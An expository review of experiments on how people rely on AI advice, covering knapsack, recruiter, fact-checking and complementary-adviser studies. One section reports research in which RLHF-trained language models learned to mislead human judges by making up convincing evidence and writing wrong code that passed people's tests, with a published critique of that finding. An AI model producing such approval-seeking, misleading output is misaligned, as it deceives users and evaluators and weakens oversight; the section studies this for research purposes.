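People followed better models more often, which is evidence that not everyone ignored the recommendations. But part of the increase may be agreement rather than reliance, because a better model more often recommends what a person would have packed anyway.

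Distrust is a less plausible explanation here than in medicine, because anyone could check the value of the recommended packing by adding up the values of its items. But a participant who dislikes computer advice in general may not have looked at the recommendation, and would look the same in the data as someone who considered it and preferred their own packing.

The design suggests two further explanations for the inferior packings. Participants packed by clicking on items one at a time, so switching to the recommendation could mean removing several items and adding others. They could also have been halfway through a swap when their packing was automatically submitted after three minutes. The researchers recorded the time spent on each problem, so one could check whether the inferior packings cluster at the time limit.

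People had little financial incentive to match the advice. The bonus depended on average performance over ten problems, so a packing 5 points below the advice cost them only about 5 pence.

An experiment that recorded people's first answers helps distinguish attachment to one's own answer from distrust of the adviser. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to predict from short summaries of company calls whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants gave their prediction and their confidence on a slider, then saw an AI prediction that the researchers randomly described as 51% or 80% accurate. The table shows how often people accepted advice that contradicted their first answer.

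| Confidence in own answer | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 45% |

People's acceptance of opposing advice varied more with their own confidence than with the adviser's stated accuracy. They accepted 42% of it when they were unsure and 23% when they were confident, compared with 36% and 27% for the two accuracy levels. The effect of stated accuracy is causal because the researchers assigned it at random, but they did not assign confidence, and people who tend to be confident may also tend to reject advice. Even unsure participants who were told the AI was 80% accurate kept their own answer more than half the time.

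These participants could not see which answer was better, while the knapsack participants could. To find out why the knapsack participants still passed up better recommendations, an experimenter could give some people a button that copies the recommendation and others a warning whenever their own packing is worth less. If the button led people to use the better recommendations, the effort of clicking in the recommended items had probably deterred them. If the warning did, they had probably not noticed that the recommendation was worth more. If neither helped, people would most likely be attached to their own work or averse to the model's.

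### Beating the better of the two

On many tasks besides packing puzzles, people often do worse than the advice available to them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after input from the AI.

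The comparison across tasks uses Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

This bar is the score from using all the answers of whichever side is more accurate on average. It is lower than the best-of-two benchmark, which is the score from using the better answer in each case. In the table's example, the bar is the adviser's 75% and the best-of-two benchmark is 90%. People in these experiments scored below the bar on average, though they could have reached it without judging any individual piece of advice if they had known whom to follow.

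People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

The formula from the previous section predicts this pattern. With the example's acceptance rates, people's accuracy with advice is 0.48 + 0.32*q*, where *q* is the adviser's accuracy. This is higher than both their own 60% and the adviser's accuracy when the adviser is right between 37.5% and about 71% of the time. Above 71%, people still gain from the advice, but they reject too much of it to match the adviser's accuracy.

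Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite an earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

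The formula gives a rough test of their suggestion. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, acceptance rates good enough to give 90% accuracy on birds would have given at least 76% on hotel reviews. People actually reached 69%, so they seem to have used the advice better on birds, the task they were better at. Alternatively, their errors may have overlapped less with the AI's on birds than on reviews.

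The knapsack results fit the same pattern. People with advice most clearly outperformed both the advice and people working alone when the advice came from q4 or q5, which were slightly worse than people alone. The experiment did not include an adviser far better than its users, the case in which the pooled results show the largest losses.

Newer experiments on generative AI show similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). The loss was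 smaller but still significant without eight outlying experiments (*g* = −0.20).

Few of the experiments measured how AI performed alone, and those that did may differ from the rest. The outcomes also range from speed to creative quality, so the averages are of little use for judging any particular job. A second AI system rechecked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

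In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each took on separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense if much of the loss comes from people overruling answers better than their own.

### Wrong advice to skilled people

Most of what researchers know about over-reliance comes from people with no special skill in the task, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Even some medical experiments use lay people. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 of them decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from a tool trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The tool trained on the skewed data made it harder for participants to tell when to rely on the advice. Doctors might have noticed that it suggested a rare disease too often.

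Professionals sometimes accept wrong output. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. But we can't tell from incidents like this how often experts over-rely on machine advice, because nobody reports the times a lawyer caught an invented citation and removed it.

A controlled experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. Its participants had relevant skills but were not leading experts. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers about long texts, and ten students with Python programming experience judged computer programs. The advice also came from a language model trained in an unusual way.

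### Advice trained to win approval

Many language models learn from people's approval as well as from people's choices and correct solutions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to get higher predicted ratings. If people can't recognise a wrong answer, they rate a convincing mistake as highly as a correct answer. A model trained this way may therefore come to make errors that people fail to notice, whereas one trained to imitate people's choices tends to repeat their errors.

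Wen and colleagues compared small language models before and after such training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Participants could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

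In the programming task, participants had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. For this task, the training reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate human checking. People in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests. In both tasks, participants earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | People's error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
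|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Participants who read arguments from the model trained on task-specific judgements chose the wrong one of two answers more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

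People kept trying after the models were trained. In the reading task they used the full three minutes before and after training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the participants' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

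These figures measure how often participants accepted wrong advice, which is not strictly over-reliance. Participants saw the model's output from the start, and some might have chosen the same wrong answer without it.

Later work casts doubt on how the misleading behaviour arose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading questions could not be answered. The reward models were not given the passages. A model trained this way could still learn to sound convincing, even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

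Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result seems to depend on details of the set-up. They did not retrain the models for the other two rows of the table, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

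The original researchers argue, in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that cutting texts short is common in practice. They withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Some real feedback is given this way, but that does not make the experiment representative of training in which the model can find the right answer.

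The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections are about how the models came to write such outputs, not how people judged them. The experiment is still good evidence that skilled people under time pressure accept many well-argued wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes models produce more of them.

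## Whether better advice makes people work less

Checking advice takes effort, and the better the adviser, the less often a check turns up a mistake. People with a very good adviser may therefore stop checking and miss the mistakes it still makes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) argues that this can leave them less accurate than people with a worse adviser, and tests the idea on professional recruiters.

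### When a check is worth the effort

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate who is either good or bad. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. From a machine's signal, the recruiter works out the probability *P* that the candidate is good. The recruiter can then act on the signal without further effort or make an effort to find out for certain. That effort subtracts *C*, between 0 and 1/2, from the recruiter's payoff.

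Acting on the signal is right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Checking is always right, but is worth only 1 − *C* after the cost of the effort. So the recruiter checks only when

*C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.2. If *P* is 0.7, hiring without a check is worth 0.7 and checking is worth 0.8, so the recruiter checks. If *P* is 0.9, hiring without a check is worth 0.9, so the recruiter skips the check and is wrong one time in ten.

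A more precise machine pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, so fewer candidates fall in the range where a check is worthwhile. In the model, the signal *s* lies between 0 and 1 and has density *a·s^(a−1)* for good candidates and *a·(1−s)^(a−1)* for bad ones. The number *a* sets the precision, from 1 (no information) upwards. With half of the candidates good and *C* at 0.2, the model gives these results:

| Adviser's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Recruiter's accuracy |
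|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

The recruiter's accuracy falls as the adviser improves, then recovers as the adviser becomes nearly perfect. The recruiter is behaving sensibly throughout, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. But the employer cares only about accuracy and is therefore worse off when it falls.

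Whether a more accurate adviser lowers the recruiter's accuracy depends on how much effort checking takes (*C*). Replacing an adviser that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time lowers the recruiter's accuracy from 99.0% to 98.4% if *C* is 0.1, but raises it from 91.0% to 92.9% if *C* is 0.3.

The result rests on the assumption that effort guarantees a correct answer. Under that assumption, a recruiter with no useful advice is always right, so imperfect advice can only lower accuracy. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were right 72% of the time without advice. If that is the best their effort can achieve, they would become more accurate by copying an adviser that is right 85% of the time, even without checking its advice. Dell'Acqua made the assumption for simplicity and expects that if effort could fail, accuracy would still dip at first but end up higher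 than it started.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, allow for fallible effort. In their model, a person who would be right with probability *P_H* after working on a case accepts advice that is right with probability *P_AI* whenever

*P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)*,

where *λ* is the cost of the effort, *γ* the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. If the person would be right 80% of the time, the effort is worth 1 penny to them, and the reward and penalty are 5 pence each, they accept any advice that is at least 70% likely to be right. Over-reliance is still possible, but only with advice between 70% and 80%. Above 80%, accepting the advice improves accuracy as well as saving effort.

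Dell'Acqua's model also assumes that a check takes the same effort however sure the recruiter already is. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) instead let the effort depend on how much uncertainty a person removes, and let people gather as little information as they like. They proved that under these assumptions, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions if there are only two possible truths, such as a good or a bad candidate. With three or more possible truths, advice can lower it. In one of their examples, someone deciding whether to treat a patient with one of three possible conditions becomes sure enough from the advice to skip tests that would have improved the decision.

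### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each candidate's real score.

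He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three advisers, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The two imperfect advisers were algorithms that software engineers had built to predict the test scores rather than recruiters' past choices. The perfect one always gave the correct answer. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their adviser was. They judged four applications without advice and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right, and then judged the 32 that counted without feedback.

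The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages of the group without advice. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The score from 1 to 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, so a confident correct decision earns 10 and a confident wrong one earns 1.

| Adviser | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Decisions that followed the advice | Seconds per application |
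|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | – | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 18.8 |

There is strong evidence that recruiters with the weakest adviser spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than any other group, though they did not click on significantly more sections. Recruiters with better advisers were not significantly faster than those working alone. The model predicts that people without advice work hardest, but here the people with the weakest adviser spent the most time. Perhaps the weak adviser gave them extra work, such as resolving disagreements with it.

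The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Users of the 75% adviser were correct 1 percentage point more often than users of the 85% adviser, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with anything from a 4-point advantage for the weaker adviser to a 2-point advantage for the stronger one. Even with a 2-point advantage, users' accuracy would have risen by much less than the 10-point improvement in the advice.

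The weaker adviser's users were 0.21 points ahead on the 10-point score, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). An extra percentage point of correct decisions can add at most 0.09 points, so more than half of the difference must come from these users being more confident when right, less confident when wrong, or both.

### Overruling good advice

The experiment became well known as evidence that good AI makes people careless. In the Harvard Business School article *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute calls the results "clear and striking". In his book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI at all. But Dell'Acqua's own estimate is a gain of 2 points over no AI, which is not significant.

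Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Mollick's account and disputes this interpretation. By his reading, people were 72.3% accurate alone, 75.4% accurate with the weaker adviser and 74.4% accurate with the stronger one, which would have scored 85% by itself. In his view, people with the stronger adviser lost about 11 points by overruling good advice and would have done better to follow the adviser every time.

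Collins had to assume that the paper's estimates are in percentage points, and the results for the perfect adviser confirm this. A decision that follows perfect advice is always correct, so the percentage of decisions that follow the advice should match the percentage that are correct. The two figures are 84.9% and 84.8%.

The same arithmetic supports his explanation. Users of the 85% adviser followed it 74% of the time and were right 74.4% of the time, so out of every 100 cases, they must have overruled it in about 18 where it was right and 8 where it was wrong. Users of the perfect adviser overruled it in 15% of cases, and were wrong each time, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was right more than 99% of the time. More experienced recruiters also gained less from perfect advice than others did (11 points against 17).

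Carelessness may still have played a part, because users of the 85% adviser accepted about half of its mistakes. But overruling correct advice hurt their performance more than twice as much as accepting wrong advice did. Dell'Acqua's model can't account for such losses because it assumes that people's checks never fail. Under that assumption, he proves that distrust of the machine never makes decisions worse, and he acknowledges that this excludes people who wrongly overrule a machine better than themselves.

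The results for the 75% adviser are harder to explain, because the 53% rate at which recruiters agreed with it is difficult to take at face value. If they had ignored the adviser and their errors had been unrelated to its own, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time. To agree only 53% of the time and still be right in 75.4% of cases, they would have had to reject about 95% of its wrong recommendations. People who are right 72% of the time alone could hardly do that unless the adviser made its mistakes on easy candidates, but the instructions said that it made them on close calls.

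Collins also criticises the descriptions of the two imperfect advisers, which differed in several phrases as well as in the accuracy figures. For example, the better adviser was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these phrases could have changed how hard people worked. If the wording was responsible, a company could keep the better adviser and describe it more modestly. The eight practice rounds would not have corrected a misleading impression, because on average a 75% adviser gets six of eight right and an 85% adviser gets 6.8.

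Collins suspects that the accuracy figures themselves had no effect. The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Participants followed a model more often when told it was 90% accurate than when told it was 70% accurate, at least until they saw it perform.

Collins also objects to the choice of outcome. He understood that Dell'Acqua had preregistered the confidence-based score and not the plain decision, but he could not check because the registration was not public. The paper states that Dell'Acqua registered both. That answers the objection, but only one of these two main measures gives even borderline support to the headline claim. Collins expects a replication to find the difference in time but not the difference in accuracy. He proposes repeating the experiment with the descriptions mixed.

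### Effort in the knapsack experiment

In the knapsack experiment, which compared six advisers instead of three, people with better advice showed no sign of working less. Sühr and colleagues found no clear pattern in the time people spent on each problem, and participants reported similarly high effort with and without advice. People who had no advice thought they would have tried less hard with it, but most of those who had advice thought they would have tried about as hard without it.

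Recruiters need effort to judge whether the advice is right, whereas people doing the knapsack task could see the value of the recommended packing on the screen and needed effort only to find a better one. Time spent is also a rough measure of effort under a three-minute limit, because someone can stare at the screen until the time runs out.

Even a large drop in effort might have reduced performance only slightly. In the researchers' regression, people who took twice as long on a problem earned about 1.7 percentage points more of the best possible value. If that relationship were causal, cutting the time by 40% would lower performance by about 1.2 points. It may not be causal, since people who take longer may also be more careful in other ways.

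### Less effort but better decisions

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured both effort and accuracy. In it, 1,501 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They first saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, adjusted so that statements rated at 70% were true about 70% of the time. They could then search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

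The researchers estimated *V(x)*, the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI gives them a probability *x* of being true. They call it a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, a designer needs to know nothing else about people's behaviour to choose what the AI should reveal.

The shape of *V* is a test of Dell'Acqua's argument. Suppose an AI used to say 50% for every statement in a group, then improves and says 10% for half of them and 90% for the rest. In his model, with *C* at 0.2, people checked all of these statements before and now check none, so their accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. If the model is right, a graph of *V* would be high in the middle and drop on either side.

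Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite shape, a roughly convex curve. People were right about 62% of the time when the AI gave a probability of 50%, and more often when it was more confident. This shape means that more informative predictions raised accuracy on average.

People worked less when the AI was sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain whether it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. In a second experiment, with 2,000 people, those who saw the AI's probability spent less time per statement than those who knew only the overall share of true statements (44.6 versus 48.3 seconds). They also consulted outside sources for fewer statements (63% versus 69%), but still judged more of them correctly (72.3% versus 68.9%).

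Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort lowered the accuracy of people's own judgement, before they combined it with the AI's, by only 0.1 percentage points overall. The loss was 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false.

People lost more accuracy by overruling the AI, which Collins argues was also true of the recruiters. Whenever the AI gave a probability below about 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate following it. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, and correcting their distrust of the AI by only 0.1. These estimates depend on a model of how people combine information, which the researchers did not register in advance.

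In the best arrangement tested, the AI judged the statements it was sure about, and people judged the rest with the AI's probability shown to them. Accuracy was 74.9%, against 73.3% for the AI alone. Hiding the probability made almost no difference (74.7%), so most of the benefit came from dividing the work.

The researchers then used their estimates to predict how accurate people would be with advice from GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. They predict that people who see all its probabilities would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with about 74% for GPT-4o. So a better adviser would still make people more accurate, though not as accurate as the adviser itself. This assumes that people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever model it came from.

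Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, got a general description of their adviser and a plain recommendation to interview or not. An adviser's reputation may lead people to work less on every case, including those where the adviser is likely to be wrong, whereas a stated probability shows them where their effort is most useful. The fact-checking experiments did not vary the adviser's reputation, so they do not rule out the effect Dell'Acqua describes.

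Accurate help may also reduce people's effort after it ends. In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and about half could ask an AI assistant for the answers to the first twelve. On later problems without the assistant, this group did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone throughout. The assistant was always accurate, so the experiment does not show whether a less accurate one would have done less harm.

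### Whether bonuses restore the effort

If people skip checks to save effort, higher pay for accuracy should make them check more. Sühr and colleagues tested bonuses on 396 people who solved knapsack problems without advice. One group could earn only the £2 base payment, and the others got an extra 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% of the best value.

The bonuses made no detectable difference. People without a bonus averaged 89.7% of the best value, and the other groups averaged between 88.6% (20 pence) and 90% (10 pence). The largest bonus raised typical pay from £2 to about £5.70. People may already have been trying as hard as they could, or extra effort may not help much with such a difficult puzzle.

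None of these groups had advice, so the experiment did not test how incentives affect people who receive it. Sühr and colleagues reason that bonuses are unlikely to change the response curve if they matter at least as much without advice as with it. But there is reason to expect bonuses to matter more with advice, because people with a recommendation have an additional way to earn more. They can compare two numbers and submit the better packing, which is easier than improving their own packing but which many participants failed to do.

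Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied both advice and pay. They asked participants about small visual details in films, choosing questions that the AI almost always answered incorrectly. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and everyone could decline to answer.

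In the first of three such experiments, bonuses raised accuracy by similar amounts with and without advice. In the other two, they helped only people who had advice. In one of these, accuracy rose from 11% to 16% with advice and stayed at about 28% without it. Participants offered bonuses also asked for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3). The assumption that bonuses matter at least as much without advice did not hold in two of the three experiments.

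These people gained by relying less on bad advice, but knapsack participants with a good adviser would have gained by relying on it more. A bonus may not help in both situations. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paying AI-assisted raters for correct ratings did not reduce over-reliance or significantly raise their overall accuracy.

Holstein and colleagues paid 180 participants to identify objects in distorted images, either by accepting an AI's answer or by solving the case themselves. With ordinary pay for correct answers, participants relied on the AI about half the time. With a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves, this fell to a fifth or less, and they relied on the AI less even for images where it was better than people. Offering the bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy. Accuracy improved when the researchers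 offered the bonus only on images where the AI was unsure.

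## Whether advisers should make the same mistakes as people

Two advisers can be equally accurate but wrong on different cases. An adviser makes human-like errors if it fails on cases that most people get wrong, and complementary errors if it fails on cases that most people get right. Advisers trained to imitate people tend to make human-like errors, since they learn to recommend what most people chose. An adviser trained on optimal solutions could show either pattern, because the problems that people find hard may or may not be hard for a computer.

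### A higher ceiling or a higher floor

Someone answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets only the first seven right. Two advisers also get seven right each. The human-like adviser gets questions 8, 9 and 10 wrong, as the person does, and the complementary adviser gets questions 1, 2 and 3 wrong.

| | Human-like adviser | Complementary adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7 | 4 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 3 |
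| Only the adviser right | 0 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Score if the person takes all the correct advice and no wrong advice | 7 | 10 |
| Score if the person takes all the wrong advice and no correct advice | 7 | 4 |

With the complementary adviser, a person who always knew when to follow the advice could answer every question correctly, because either the person or the adviser is always right. But the person can also lose accuracy by giving up correct answers for the adviser's wrong ones. The human-like adviser doesn't carry this risk, because in this extreme example it always repeats the person's own answer, so following it changes nothing.

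As before, let *a* be the share of correct opposing advice that people take and *b* the share of wrong opposing advice that they take. With the complementary adviser, the score is 7 + 3*a* − 3*b*, which is above 7 whenever people take correct opposing advice more often than wrong opposing advice.

The same reasoning works when the errors overlap only in part. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone, *G* the share of cases where only the adviser is right, and *B* the share where only the person is right. Then

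*accuracy with advice = h + aG − bB*.

The adviser's own accuracy is *h + G − B*, so two equally accurate advisers have the same *G − B*. The complementary adviser's *G* and *B* are both larger by the same amount *d*, so switching to it changes the person's accuracy by (*a − b*)*d*. If *a* and *b* are the same for both advisers, complementary advice is therefore better for anyone with at least some ability to tell good advice from bad. But *a* and *b* may differ between advisers, because someone who has watched an adviser fail on an easy question may stop listening to it on the hard ones.

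### An experiment with equally accurate advisers

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested how 901 participants responded to the two kinds of adviser on three tasks with 50 cases each. Participants made the same kind of speed-dating predictions as in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, predicted whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years, or judged from a photograph whether a person was over 21.

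To learn which cases people find hard, the researchers had 305 people, about 100 per task, answer all 50 cases without advice. These people were right 59% of the time on dating, 59% on reoffending and 72% on age. Each task had some cases that nearly everyone got right and others that most people got wrong.

They then built the advisers by taking the true answers and flipping some of them. The human-like adviser was wrong on the cases that the fewest people had got right, the complementary adviser on the cases that the most people had got right, and a third adviser on cases chosen at random. Each adviser came in two versions. One was as accurate as a majority vote of the 305 people (64% on dating, 60% on reoffending and 76% on age), and the other was 84% accurate on every task.

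None of these advisers learned from human choices. But the less accurate human-like adviser was wrong on exactly the cases where the majority had been wrong, so on these yes-or-no tasks it always gave the majority's answer. An adviser that had learned to imitate human choices perfectly would do the same. The experiment is therefore more informative about imitation-trained advice than the knapsack study, where all six models learned from optimal solutions.

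In the main experiment, 596 other people each worked on one task with one adviser. For every case, they gave an answer, saw the advice and answered again. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right. They got no feedback on the remaining 25, and they gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Out of 100 cases | Human-like errors | Random errors | Complementary errors |
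|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser contradicted the first answer | 25.6 | 44.3 | 56.8 |
| Person switched to the advice | 11.1 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Share of opposing advice taken | 43% | 31% | 26% |

People were much more likely to accept advice that contradicted them when it came from a human-like adviser. But the complementary adviser contradicted them more than twice as often, so it changed more answers in total (15 in every 100, compared with 11 for the human-like adviser). The human-like adviser would suit a company that wants people to listen on the few occasions when its system disagrees with them, while the complementary adviser would suit one that wants its system to influence as many decisions as possible.

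The difference in persuasiveness was about 15 percentage points in a regression that adjusted for the task, the adviser's accuracy and the half of the experiment. In the same regression, advisers that were right 84% of the time persuaded people 18 points more often than the less accurate ones, which were right 67% of the time on average. So where an adviser made its mistakes affected its persuasiveness almost as much as a 17-point difference in accuracy.

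### Good and bad advice alike

More persuasive advice helps only if people take the right pieces of it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore ran a second regression that separated correct from wrong advice. It implies these rates:

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Complementary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct opposing advice taken | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Wrong opposing advice taken | 34% | 21% | 12% |

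People took more of the human-like adviser's good advice, and also more of its bad advice. The researchers conclude that they have no evidence that similarity helps people tell the two apart. (The rates for random errors are typical of other experiments. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people took 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice.)

If anything, people separated good from bad advice better with the complementary adviser, where the two rates differ by 23 points instead of 13. This may be because complementary advisers' mistakes are easier to spot, not because these advisers make people more discerning. Their wrong advice falls on cases that most people find easy, while a human-like adviser's falls on cases where most people would have made the same mistake themselves.

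The published figures allow a rough estimate of what this did to accuracy. People were right about 63% of the time alone, and the advisers about 75% of the time, averaged over the tasks and both accuracy levels. Given how often each adviser contradicted people, the human-like one must have been right alone in about 19 cases out of 100 and the person right alone in about 7. For the complementary adviser the numbers are about 34 and 22. Multiplying by the rates in the table gives:

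| Out of 100 cases | Human-like errors | Complementary errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected by taking good advice | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Correct answers lost by taking bad advice | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Net gain | about 6.5 | about 9.5 |

This agrees in direction with the researchers' own test, in which final accuracy was slightly higher with complementary advisers. That result was borderline significant (p < 0.05) and came from an exploratory analysis, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

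People left much more of the complementary adviser's potential unused. By the same estimate, the best-of-two benchmark was about 98% with complementary errors and 82% with human-like errors, while people reached about 73% and 70%, respectively. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured this shortfall directly and found it significantly larger with complementary advisers (p < 0.001).

People's reluctance to follow the complementary adviser does not appear to have lowered their accuracy. By these estimates, if they had taken its advice as readily as they took the human-like adviser's, they would have corrected about 4 more mistakes in every 100 cases but lost about 5 more correct answers. They needed a way to recognise its good advice, and trusting all of its advice more would not have given them one.

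The complementary adviser raised accuracy more than the human-like adviser on cases that most people got wrong. On cases that most people got right, the human-like adviser helped the remaining few correct themselves, while the complementary adviser led some people away from correct answers. An organisation that can tolerate failures on difficult cases but not on obvious ones might reasonably choose the human-like adviser and accept slightly lower average accuracy.

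The advisers were designed to make errors only on the hardest cases or only on the easiest, which a real model would rarely do. The participants were also lay people, so the experiment does not show how a judge would respond to the reoffending predictions.

### Why a human-like adviser persuades more

One explanation is that people thought less of the complementary adviser. In the first half of the experiment, they saw it fail on cases they found easy, and such failures may look absurd. They later rated it 0.4 points less useful and 0.6 points less predictable than the human-like adviser on a five-point scale. They also guessed that it was right 6 percentage points less often, although the two were equally accurate.

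In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024, *Human Learning about AI*) similarly found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for an AI too. People therefore treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that it is bad in general. This can lead them to reject a system that performs well overall.

Reputation does not explain all the results, though. People rated the adviser with random errors about as useful and accurate as the human-like one, yet they followed its advice 12 points less often when it disagreed with them.

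Another possibility is that the two advisers contradict people in different situations. When someone disagrees with a human-like adviser that is right, the case is usually one that most people get right, so the person may have made a slip that they are happy to correct. With a complementary adviser, the case is often one where most people make the same mistake, perhaps with confidence. In the share-price experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, acceptance of opposing advice differed by 17 points between the human-like and complementary advisers, and by slightly more than that depending on how confident people were.

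The regressions by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues account for some questions attracting more switches than others, but not for how sure each person was. A cleaner comparison would use only the cases where both advisers gave the same advice. When both advisers were 84% accurate, they were wrong on different cases, so they agreed on 68% of cases. If people still followed the human-like adviser more on those cases, its reputation would be the likely reason.

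### Trading agreement for accuracy

If reputation is the reason, a designer faces a trade-off. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, put it into a formal model. A person who is confident keeps their own answer. A person who is unsure takes the advice with probability *r*, where

*r = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the adviser contradicts the person)*.

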